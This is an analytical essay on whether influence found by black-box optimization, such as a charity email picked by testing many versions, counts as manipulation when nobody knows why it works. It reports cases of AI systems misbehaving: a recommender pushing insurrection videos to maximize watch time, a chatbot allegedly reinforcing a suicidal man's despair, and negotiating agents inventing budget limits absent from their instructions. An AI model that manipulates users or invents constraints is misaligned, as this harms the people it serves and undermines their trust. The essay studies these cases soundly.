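# Can influence count as manipulation when nobody understands why it works?

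## What it means to influence people without knowing why it works

Manipulation is a form of influence that people usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. It includes guilt trips, misleading advertisements and peer pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sets out several rival definitions, none of which is generally agreed on. In most standard examples, the manipulator has some idea of how the tactic works. Someone who guilt-trips a friend, for example, knows roughly how guilt affects people.

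An automated program can test many messages, images or replies and find one that reliably changes what people do, even though neither its makers, nor the people it affects, nor any expert can say why. We can call this unexplained influence, meaning that its effect is well established but nobody can explain it in terms of reasons or psychology. Can it be manipulation, and does the lack of an explanation make it illegitimate? The answers matter for advertising, politics and AI systems that companies train on human ratings and clicks.

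### A donation request found by search

A hypothetical charity emails people to ask for money, and 5% of those who receive its usual request give. The charity sets up a program that produces 1,000 versions of the request, which differ in wording, order and layout but contain only true statements. The program sends each version to 1,000 random people, records the share who give, and ranks the versions by that share.

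The top score is easy to misread. Suppose all 1,000 versions are equally good, each with a true rate of 5%. Their scores will still differ by luck. The standard error of a 5% rate measured on 1,000 people is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives formulas for how far above the average the largest of n random draws from a bell curve should fall, which is about 3.24 standard errors for n = 1,000. The luckiest message should therefore score about 5 + 3.24 × 0.69, or a little over 7%. The charity could announce an improvement of more than 40% even though all the versions were equally good.

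Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that choosing the version with the highest measured result means choosing partly for noise, so the winner's score tends to overstate how well it will do later. The problem shrinks when one version is far ahead, but some of it remains because the top version will usually have been lucky as well as good. Berman and colleagues compare several statistical corrections and find that none does best in every setting. The simplest remedy is to test the winner on new people, because their responses played no part in choosing it.

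So the charity runs a fresh test. It sends the winning version to 10,000 new people and the old request to another 10,000. Of the first group 900 give, and of the second 500. The difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.36, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 3.3 to 4.7 points. Luck is no longer a serious explanation. (The search may still have passed over some even better version. Berman and colleagues call that loss regret, and a fresh test of the winner does nothing about it, but it has no bearing on whether the effect is real.)

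The winning version, which we can call the charity message, raises giving from 5% to 9%, and nobody can say why. The staff compare the two requests and see no difference that should matter so much. Psychologists have guesses about the cause, but these fail to predict which of the other versions did well. About 500 of the 900 donors would presumably have given anyway, but nobody can tell which ones, because each person saw only one request.

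### Trying things and keeping what works

The charity uses black-box optimization, which means trying many variants, measuring the result of each and keeping what scores best, without a theory of why it scores well. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally. A function f assigns a number to each input x in a set X. The optimizer can measure f(x) for any x it tries, though each measurement uses resources, and it has no other information about f. For the charity, x is a message and f(x) is the share of recipients who give.

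The charity's search through a fixed list is about the crudest kind. Vizier, the Google service that Golovin and colleagues built, uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Google has used it to tune font sizes, thumbnail sizes and color schemes on its websites, and once to improve a chocolate chip cookie recipe using ratings from people in its cafes. The cookies got much better over several weeks, though the procedure neither needed nor produced a theory of taste. Golovin and colleagues remark that a complex system becomes a black box when it is "easier to experiment with than to understand", which describes people fairly well.

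Influence by trial and error is much older than machine learning. John H. Patterson, who started the National Cash Register Company in 1884, compiled his best salesmen's talks into a 450-word script and, according to Selling Power (2010), fired those who failed or refused to memorize it. By the 1920s advertisers were printing coded coupons to trace each order to the advertisement behind it. In *Scientific Advertising*, the copywriter Claude Hopkins (1923) wrote that he had such returns for nearly two thousand headlines for one product, and he warned that an advertiser's own judgment errs "often nine times in ten". Still, Hopkins believed that he and his colleagues understood the causes. He used headline tests to learn whether readers cared more about, say, beauty or cleanliness, either of which a buyer could give as a reason.

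Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign came closer to the charity's position. Its staff tested as many as 18 variants of an email appeal before sending the best one to tens of millions of subscribers, Bloomberg Businessweek (2012) reported. One June email went out with the subject line "I will be outspent". The campaign had projected from small test mailings that this line would raise about $2.54 million and the weakest about $0.40 million, according to The Daily Dot. The staff bet on the results and usually lost. "We were so bad at predicting what would win", said Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics. They did form some theories afterwards, such as that a casual subject line works because it looks like mail from a friend. But ugly formatting kept beating attractive formatting, which surprised Showalter, and each success wore off, so the team had to test again.

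That last detail matters here too, because without an explanation for the effect, the charity can't tell when it will stop. The fresh test establishes the 9% only for one kind of recipient at one time. To find out whether it holds for other recipients or at other times, the charity can do little except run more tests.

### What exactly nobody knows

"Nobody knows why it works" can hide several kinds of ignorance. A person may not know that an influence is occurring, or what its aim is, or how large it is, or by what mechanism it works. It also matters who is in the dark. It may be the target, or the deployer who puts the message to use, or the system that found it (in whatever sense a program can know things), or science at large. The charity message looks like this:

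| | Recipient | Charity | Search program | Science at large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That influence is occurring | Sees an appeal, but probably not that a search picked the wording | Knows | Holds a score for each version | Can learn it from the charity |
| Its aim | Knows: donations | Knows | Contains a number to maximize | Can learn it from the charity |
| Its size | Does not know | Knows: 5% to 9% | Holds the measured rates | Can learn it from the charity |
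| Its mechanism | Does not know | Does not know | Contains no account of it | Does not know |

Only the bottom row is empty in every column. In an ordinary swindle, the swindler knows nearly everything about the scheme, while the victim knows almost nothing. With unexplained influence, neither side knows the mechanism, but the charity still knows that the wording works and by how much, which its recipients don't.

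Definitions of manipulation sometimes fail to separate these kinds of ignorance. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, reports an early account by the political theorist Alan Ware, which requires that the target either not know or not understand the ways in which someone affects his choices. The recipient of the charity message meets the second half of that condition, but so would the charity's own director if she received a copy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them, and suggest measuring it by how poorly people understand the system's operation. By that measure, an appeal sent openly under the charity's own name could count as highly covert. The measure may work well enough where a system does conceal something, but nobody understands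 why this appeal works, so the recipient's poor understanding would not show that anything was hidden.

Carroll and colleagues also say that the deployer can be the one who doesn't understand how the influence works. They point out that the designers of a black-box model do not fully understand its behavior, and that the model may follow manipulative strategies the designers do not understand.

### Reasons, psychology and the brain

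"Mechanism" is ambiguous because it can refer to a person's reasons for a choice or to the brain processes that produced it. A reason-level explanation cites what the person took as a reason, such as a donor giving because she read that the shelter had run out of beds. A neural explanation describes what happened in her brain. In principle, a neuroscientist could trace every step from her seeing the appeal to her pressing the donate button and still not know what, if anything, she saw as a reason for giving.

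Influence can also have a psychological explanation, which need not cite anything the person would offer as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Hardly any patient would defend the choice by pointing to the phrasing. But psychologists recognize the pattern as a framing effect, so people know what a surgeon would be exploiting and can argue about whether the surgeon should. They can't have that argument about the charity message, because nobody knows what it exploits. A brain scan would help only if somebody could translate it into an account of what donors noticed, felt or believed.

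The donors can't settle the matter by saying why they gave. If asked, they will say that they wanted to help, which is a reason-level explanation and quite possibly a true one. This explains why people give to the charity at all, but since the old request offered the same reason, it does not explain why 9% give instead of 5%.

Two explanations fit the 9% giving rate equally well. The new wording may make the need easier to grasp, so that people respond to a good reason they had previously skimmed past, or it may set off a flash of guilt out of all proportion to the situation. The first sounds like good writing and the second like manipulation. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, writes that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The charity's search treats every phrase as a lever, since it measures only the giving rate,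 but a phrase found this way could still give people a good reason to donate.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion means influencing people by giving them reasons they can assess. At the other extreme, coercion means applying so much pressure, typically through a threat, that no one could reasonably expect the target to resist. Much influence falls between the two. In an early account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. They count this as manipulation.

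The charity message is not coercion, since anyone can delete it without consequence. Whether it is rational persuasion depends on why it works, which nobody knows. It contains true reasons for giving, but the extra donations may have nothing to do with them. Even if the message is neither persuasion nor coercion, that doesn't show that it is manipulation. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one good outfit does little to justify, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

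The identification question, which forms of influence are manipulation, is therefore separate from the evaluation question, when and why manipulation is wrong. Most people would think, for example, that an interrogator acts rightly in manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. But the answers to the two questions constrain each other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that it is wrong to wear a suit to impress an interviewer. The charity message might be manipulation and still be justified by the good the money does, or it might not be manipulation and still be objectionable, perhaps because nobody can explain why it works.

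Many accounts of manipulation classify it by what it does to the target, such as bypassing their reason, tricking them or pressuring them. Telling which of these has happened requires an explanation of how the influence works, which is missing here. It is more useful to compare the accounts by what one would have to examine to apply them. Some philosophers examine what the influencer intended or failed to care about. Others examine hiddenness, meaning whether the target is aware of the influence or could easily become aware of it. A third test is whether the influence bypassed the target's deliberation or made it worse. A fourth concerns how the influence was selected, and whether the message is in use partly because of the way it tends to move people. The last is consent, meaning whether people have agreed, or would agree, to being influenced in this way.

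The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm much like the charity's, which tries variations on a digital platform and keeps those that increase a targeted behavior. Such a program could well end up with features that people would call manipulative if a person had deliberately chosen them. In the charity's case, someone chose to run the search and send the wording that performed best, but nobody chose that wording for its effect on a reader's mind, because nobody knows what that effect is.

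## Views that require someone to intend the influence

Many philosophers hold that manipulation requires a certain state of mind in whoever exerts the influence, but they disagree about which one. The charity's staff aren't trying to mislead anyone or make anyone feel guilty, and they don't know whether the message does either. Their message counts as manipulation on some of these views but not on others.

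### Why intention seems to matter

A person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat says something false but does not lie, because lying means asserting what you don't believe. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that manipulation has the same structure. He says that, ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. On his account, acting manipulatively means trying to make someone fall short of these ideals.

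Noggle points out that the same technique can be manipulative or harmless depending on the influencer's aim. He repeats a story in which B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. A psychologist who uses the same kind of conditioning to help a patient want what she already thinks she should want is providing therapy. Similarly, someone might describe starving children vividly to play on a listener's feelings, or in a sincere attempt to get him to give their suffering its proper weight. Noggle concludes that no list of inherently manipulative techniques could distinguish these cases, because they differ in the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person.

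Requiring intention also explains why accidental influence doesn't count as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

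Deliberate influence can be objectionable even where some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door. He can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the charity has to use some wording, and any wording will affect readers, but that alone doesn't entitle it to choose a wording for its effect.

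Noggle adds the practical argument that it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. If manipulation depended on what happens in a reader's mind, the charity's staff could not know whether they were manipulating anyone. On Noggle's account, they can find out by examining their own motives. This argument is weaker than the comparison with lying, though. We forbid restaurants to serve contaminated food even though a cook can't always detect it, and the rule is useful because it makes cooks careful.

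### What the charity's staff intend

Noggle's definition needs a standard for what counts as falling short. He chooses the influencer's view of what would be ideal for the target over an objective standard or the target's own. He does so partly because reasonable people disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, and partly because of the parallel with lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. It follows that a sincere influencer never manipulates, however misguided he is. Noggle accepts this even for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, adding that such a person may be doing something worse than manipulation.

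Claudia Mills's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also depends on what the influencer believes. A manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Noggle regards her account as nearly equivalent to his for influence on beliefs, but he thinks it misses cases in which someone changes another person's desires or emotions without offering any reason.

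The charity message isn't manipulation on either account. The staff believe every sentence in it and think the reasons it gives are good ones. If psychologists discovered ten years later that it had worked by setting off undue guilt, it still wouldn't count as manipulation, because nobody was trying to do that. Mills's remark about manipulators treating reasons as causal levers does fit the charity's search, but her definition also requires the manipulator to know that the reason is a bad one.

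Suppose a second charity finds the same message by the same method. Its director sends it because she believes the wording makes people feel irrationally guilty, but it works by making the need easier to grasp. On Noggle's account she acts manipulatively, because he counts attempts, even though her donors read the same words as everyone else and respond to a good reason. Similarly, a person who says something she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. But this judgment is about the director, so it doesn't tell donors whether their own decisions to give were sound.

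People can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. A host who serves satay to a guest without knowing he is allergic to it intends to serve satay, but doesn't intend to make him ill. The charity's staff intend to send the version that raises the most money. If that version works through guilt, they are also sending a version that works through guilt, but not intentionally.

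Some definitions that focus on the target's reasoning also require intention. Jason Hanna, quoted in the encyclopedia, writes of the "intentional use of nonrational means" that make a person's deliberation worse. The staff could meet this condition without knowing it if they need only intend to use the message, but they don't meet it if they must also intend the means to be nonrational.

### Recklessness instead of a plan to mislead

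According to Cardiff University's article, most philosophers who work on manipulation accept a weaker requirement than Noggle's. They think a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, while showing insufficient concern for that person as an agent. In Marcia Baron's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the manipulator aims to get the other person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. She need not be aware of having that aim.

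Kate Manne uses the example of a woman named Joan to test how little awareness manipulation requires. Joan showers relatives with expensive presents when she feels they have neglected her. She doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but in Manne's description the gifts look like a manipulative attempt to do so. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

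Anyone who thinks that manipulation takes conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. It is harder to deny this of young children, who often seem manipulative before they can form such complicated intentions. The encyclopedia's entry calls it counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children can't manipulate. Noggle partly maintains the denial, saying that a child who sulks because he honestly believes he deserves more attention isn't acting manipulatively.

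Joan's unconscious aim of making her relatives feel bad is believable because it explains why she gives lavish presents to the very people who neglect her. But the giving rates fully explain the charity staff's choice, so there is no need to suppose that they secretly wanted to make anyone feel guilty. Manne's example shows at most that people can have aims they don't acknowledge. It doesn't show that they can manipulate through an effect they never aimed at, even unconsciously.

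Baron's recklessness standard is more likely to count the charity's influence as manipulation. The staff have the aim she describes, since they want people to give. The fact that any one recipient has only a 9% chance of giving doesn't change that. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites the legal example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he still intended to.

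Whether the staff are reckless depends on what they knew and what they did about it. Ashton explains that in the UK, recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence is a lower standard. According to the legal scholars Gervais and Nay in *The Phantom Agent*, it depends on whether a reasonable person should have been aware of the risk.

Knowing that they can't explain the message doesn't by itself make the staff reckless, since few fundraisers could say exactly why their appeals work. This charity differs in that nothing in its search favored versions that inform people over versions that upset them. The effect is also large for a change of wording alone, so the staff have some reason to suspect that donors are responding to more than the facts. They could check without explaining the effect, for example by asking donors a month later whether they are glad they gave,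 or by counting how many want their money back. If they suspected a problem and mailed the message to a million people without checking, they would come close to Baron's description.

The accounts therefore give different verdicts depending on what the staff believe and do:

| The staff | Noggle | Mills | Baron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know why the message works, check on donors and find no problem | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation |
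| Suspect that it works through undue guilt and send it without checking | Not manipulation, unless they are trying to cause the guilt | Not manipulation, unless they know they are offering a bad reason | Probably manipulation |
| Believe that it works through undue guilt and send it for that reason | Manipulation | Manipulation only if they pass off a bad reason as a good one | Manipulation |

Baron seems to be right about the middle row. People who suspect that their appeal exploits its readers and prefer not to find out are much like people who know. Criminal courts sometimes treat the two alike. Gervais and Nay explain that under the doctrine of willful blindness, deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. Courts also treat the means to an end as intended. Ashton cites a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption, where the court found that he had still intended to corrupt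 a public official. By the same reasoning, if staff who avoid finding out count as knowing that guilt is their means, they also count as intending it. Noggle could reply that they still weren't trying to lead anyone astray, but then he would have to call what they did wrong something other than manipulation.

### The engineer who did not foresee the harm

Cardiff University's article describes an engineer who, unlike the charity, doesn't know which messages she will be sending. She works at Instagram and builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive but can't look away, so both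 groups watch and click a lot. The engineer didn't expect any of this, yet the algorithm seems to have manipulated at least the viewers who were repelled.

Supporters of a strict intent requirement can reply that no manipulation occurred. The engineer wasn't trying to lead anyone astray, and the algorithm wasn't trying to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expects many people to find this unappealing, but the reply doesn't make the harm any smaller. A driver who hits a pedestrian by accident does the same damage as one who aims at him, and we still call only one of them a murderer. Supporters can also follow Sven Nyholm in calling such influence "manipulation-like". (The article itself prefers a proposal by Pepp and colleagues, who drop intent and look at why the algorithm shows what it shows.)

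Others would say that manipulation did occur, because the engineer was careless. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative simply because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation, a position close to Klenk's indifference view. The engineer in the story wasn't reckless, since she had no idea of the danger, but she may have been negligent if a reasonable engineer would have realized that rewarding watch time can promote videos that people hate but keep watching. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence accumulates about how AI systems pursue their objectives, companies' claims that they were unaware of the risk will become less credible.

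Carelessness works better as a reason to blame the engineer than as a test of whether the viewers were manipulated. Suppose that a second engineer builds the same recommender, tests it by the best methods available and still misses the pattern. Her users see the same videos and react in the same way. It would be odd to say that the first recommender manipulates people and the second doesn't. Also, nobody lies by being careless, so anyone who thinks manipulation can be negligent has to give up the parallel with lying that made the intent requirement attractive.

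### Whether the system has an intention of its own

Another way to keep the intent requirement is to attribute the intention to the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They want to separate systems that influence people systematically from those that do so by chance. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they don't excuse its designers. The charity's search fits neither category well, because the effect of the message it picked isn't due to chance, but sorting 1,000 percentages is hardly planning.

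Carroll and colleagues also summarize two definitions of intention that are more exact. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it performs the action, had other actions available, and the action's expected utility was at least as high as that of any other. The expected utility is calculated from the system's own model of the world and utility function. The charity's program easily meets the first two conditions. It also has something like a utility function, the share of recipients who give. Whether it has a model of the world depends on whether a table of measured giving rates counts as one. If it does, the program intends to pick the winning message, but that intention is still about messages, and the table contains nothing about what the message does to readers.

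Ashton's definition concerns results rather than actions, which makes it more useful here. It has four conditions, and the program can meet them for one result while failing them for another:

| Ashton's condition | More donations | Undue guilt in readers |
|---|---|---|
| Other actions are available | Yes, 1,000 versions | Yes, 1,000 versions |
| The system can observe when the result occurs | Yes | No |
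| The system foresees that the action causes the result | Arguably, once it has the measured rates | No |
| The result benefits the system | Yes, if a higher score is a benefit | Only if guilt raises donations |

So at most the program intends to raise donations, which the staff also openly intend. It can't intend to exploit anyone's guilt, since it has no information about guilt. The point also applies beyond crude searches. Ashton notes that some capable algorithms may not predict the results of their actions at all. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn rewards without building a model of what those actions do, and such programs have reached superhuman levels in various games.

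Criminal law also counts some side effects as intended, which lawyers call oblique intent. In an example from the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers but knows they will almost certainly die. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to such cases. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as a goal. But the bomber knows what will happen to the passengers, whereas neither the charity nor its program knows what happens in a donor's mind.

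An English trial judge once told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. Ashton points out that one can more or less do this with an algorithm. The charity's program contains messages and percentages. A large neural network is harder to read, but it may contain more. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to represent the state of the board. A recommender could similarly learn to represent a viewer's mood. It might then meet Ashton's conditions for intending to exploit that mood, while a simple search that picked the same video would not.

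One can also test for intent using only a system's behavior. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system that adjusts its behavior to keep its influence over people is plausibly acting on a plan. If donors grew tired of the winning message and the charity left its search running, the program would find a new one that worked. It would therefore pass this test without any model of people. But passing would show only that the program pursues donations, which it could do with either honest or manipulative appeals.

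### What legislators require

A lack of intent is a practical problem for the law because serious crimes usually require intent. Ashton describes a gap in criminal liability that can arise when a company's algorithm does something that would be a crime for a human. If the company didn't intend the act, it isn't guilty of using the algorithm as a tool. It isn't an accessory either, because the algorithm has committed no crime.

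In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) counts intention among the components of manipulation but thinks it may be impossible to prove that an AI system has criminal intent. The paper discusses a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot, which had allegedly reinforced his despair. A group of academics wrote in an open letter that a human in the chatbot's place would have been guilty of incitement to suicide.

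The European Parliament faced this problem when it amended the draft EU AI Act in June 2023. Its version of Article 5(1)(a) would have banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban covered systems with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system also had to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The mention of effects suggests that nobody needs to have aimed at the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that someone or something must have used the manipulative technique on purpose.

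In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) take "purposefully" to refer to the system's own intent, relying on Carroll and colleagues' definition and Ashton's four conditions. On that reading, a search with no model of people would be hard to classify as purposefully manipulative, however much harm it did. A company could then reduce its legal risk by using a cruder system, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted.

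The ban on subliminal techniques might close this loophole, since "purposefully" doesn't qualify that part of the sentence. Franklin and colleagues favor a broad definition of such techniques, which includes influence that works in ways the target is unlikely to be aware of. Their definition would cover both the charity message and the engineer's recommender. The ban probably still wouldn't apply to the charity, because a small gift to a genuine charity isn't a significant harm, but it might apply to the company that showed its users calls for insurrection and advertisements for guns.

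### Where the law can find an intention

Courts have often decided cases without determining what a party actually intended. Gervais and Nay point to an American case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Corporations don't have minds, but courts convict them of crimes by attributing to them the intentions and knowledge of their employees. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people behind it responsible, without deciding whether the system really intends anything.

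They propose that courts consider how independently a system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is and where its owners deploy it. To show that current systems can be highly persistent, they gave an AI agent a programming task and sabotaged its environment in 50 trials. The agent switched methods and sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents made up budget limits that were not in their instructions. Courts treat such behavior in humans as evidence of purpose, but it shows purpose toward the assigned goal, not necessarily toward everything the system does to reach it.

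The charity's search scores low on most of these factors, since it works through a fixed list and meets no obstacles. It also isn't opaque in Gervais and Nay's sense, which applies to systems whose behavior nobody can reconstruct. They suggest that courts draw adverse inferences against companies that can't explain what their systems did. The charity can explain exactly what its program did, but not why the donors behaved as they did. Gervais and Nay also recommend rules that require companies to keep records and allow audits, but these wouldn't help the charity explain the donors' behavior.

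Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that the intention behind a machine learning system's influence is human. Every such system begins with an objective that a person chose. Other people then select the training data, decide who will use the system, and add safeguards or leave them out. In Hilbert's view, the intention remains human even when the system behaves unexpectedly. That would change only if a system replaced its own objective with one that owed nothing to human input, and he says no such system exists.

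How much responsibility each person bears depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares the maker of a die that can land only one way, who knows the result of every roll, with the maker of a fair die, who chose only the odds. The second maker may still be responsible for a rare run of rolls if they knew that such a run would cause damage.

Hilbert is right that someone always chose the objective. The charity chose to maximize the share of people who give, and the engineer chose watch time and clicks. But this establishes only the harmless half of Baron's definition, the aim of getting people to do something, which an honest fundraiser also has. Hilbert also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. Even if the charity's message works through guilt, this principle doesn't show that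 the staff intended to use guilt, because they knowingly chose only the wording and had no idea that guilt was involved.

This may not matter for Hilbert's purposes, because his subject is liability, and he holds that a company can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody intended the specific output. He sees American courts moving in this direction. In a case against Meta and Google, the judge held that the law shielding platforms from liability for what their users post does not protect design choices such as maximizing engagement. The jury awarded damages and found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The engineer's employer would have reason to worry about a case like that, but the charity would have much less, since it is hard to name a harm it should have foreseen from a true request for a small donation. Even if the charity were not liable,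 a donor could still ask whether it had manipulated her.

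## Views that require the influence or its aim to be hidden

A donor who finds out about the search might complain that the charity influenced her without her knowing. Several philosophers think that such ignorance is what makes influence manipulative, but they disagree about whether she must be ignorant of how the influence works or of what the influencer wants. The two views differ on the charity message, because anyone can see that it asks for money but nobody can see why it raises so much.

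### Influence that the target cannot see

Alan Ware's condition for manipulation is that the target doesn't know or understand how someone is affecting her choices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, similarly describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Almost any influence fits these descriptions, since nobody fully understands why even an ordinary request persuades some people and not others.

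A defender can reply that a rough understanding is enough. A smoker who sees a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette pack can't explain the psychology of disgust, but he can tell that the photograph is meant to put him off smoking, and roughly how. Readers of the charity message know roughly why people give to charity, but nobody has even a rough idea why this wording nearly doubles the number of readers who give.

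Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the best-known version of the view. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. But Klenk points out in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023) that they regard exploiting vulnerabilities only as the means of manipulation, and hiddenness as its one necessary condition. The distinction matters for the charity message because nobody knows whether it exploits a vulnerability.

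Whether the message is hidden influence in this sense depends on how specifically we describe the influence. Readers can see the appeal, and the charity could easily tell them about the search, but readers couldn't find out why the wording works however hard they tried. Susser and colleagues have in mind a person who tries to understand what is affecting her decision, so the message probably counts as hidden.

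Alan Strudler's *Deception Unraveled* (2005), which the encyclopedia also quotes, instead treats it as sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events "has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of that chain". Suppose a shopkeeper pays a man to pose as a customer and admire a coat in front of a shopper. This works only while the shopper doesn't know he was paid. By contrast, a café customer may not know that the owner chose comfortable chairs to make people stay longer, but she would probably stay just as long if she did. Nobody can tell from reading the charity message which case it resembles.

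### Aims that the influencer conceals

Radim Bělohrad holds that a manipulator always hides her real intentions by projecting different ones, as Iago does when he pretends to be Othello's friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the appeal of this view by noting that a person who knows that someone is influencing her, but not for what purpose, may not think to resist. On Whitfield's definition in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022), manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions toward the target. He gives the example of a lobbying organization that prints its marketing to look like utility bills so that people will pay attention to it.

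The charity message isn't manipulation on either definition, because it asks for a donation, which is what the charity wants. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) reports that Bělohrad admits victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but thinks we should ask whether she could be explicit about her intentions. The charity is already explicit about its intentions. But if the search had been allowed to produce misleading messages and had selected a subject line that looked like a payment reminder, Whitfield's definition would probably apply, even though no human had thought of the subject line.

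Black-box optimization does provide another kind of deniability. If someone accuses the staff of exploiting guilt, they can truthfully say they didn't know the message did that. A fundraiser who hoped for a message that exploits guilt could run the same search and say the same thing, but she would be hiding her intention. In *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, Fus-Holmedal (2025) links the rise of manipulative political speech to the similar deniability speakers get from devices such as dogwhistles, which are coded phrases whose second meaning they can disown.

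### When nobody is hiding anything

Something can be hidden without anyone having hidden it, like a crack inside an axle. Read literally, Susser and colleagues' definition covers this kind of hiddenness as well as deliberate concealment, because it depends only on what the target knows and could find out.

Cohen describes a drug company that makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, though the company has said nothing false. Suppose another company tests a dozen colors, finds that blue sells best and never learns why. Its buyers are in the same position as the first company's, because an association they don't notice is affecting their judgment and they can't correct for it. But the first company could tell its buyers about the association, while the second could tell them only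 about its test.

There are two separate reasons to object to hidden influence. People can't resist or allow for what they can't see, whether or not anybody else can see it, and someone may be taking advantage of knowing more than they do. Only the first reason applies to the mechanism of the charity message. I think influence hidden from everyone is different from concealment, not an extreme case of it, because concealing something requires someone who knows about it.

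In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2021) suggests that on the hidden-influence view, manipulators must hide their influence on purpose. If so, the charity's staff don't manipulate anyone through the mechanism, since they can't hide what they don't know. They could still hide the search. But Cohen distinguishes deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, and cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive when people clearly expect it, or when someone has promised or has a professional duty to provide it. Few donors expect a charity to explain how it tests its emails.

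If influence can count as hidden without anyone hiding it on purpose, then whether a message is hidden influence depends on what scientists have discovered. If psychologists published an explanation of why the wording works that was easy to find, the message would stop being hidden influence, even for readers who never looked it up.

### A label on the email

The charity could print a line above its appeal: "This wording was chosen because it raises donations." Readers already knew the aim, but this line would also tell them how the charity chose the wording. The charity could also say how many versions it tested, how much this one increases donations, and that it doesn't know why. Readers would then know everything relevant that the charity knows, but still nobody would understand why the wording works.

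| | What must be hidden | Without the label | With the full label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ware | How the influence works | Hidden | Still hidden |
| Susser and colleagues | An influence that the target couldn't easily discover | Probably hidden | The search is open, but the mechanism is hidden |
| Strudler | A chain of events that works only because the target is unaware of it | Unknown | Depends on whether the effect survives |
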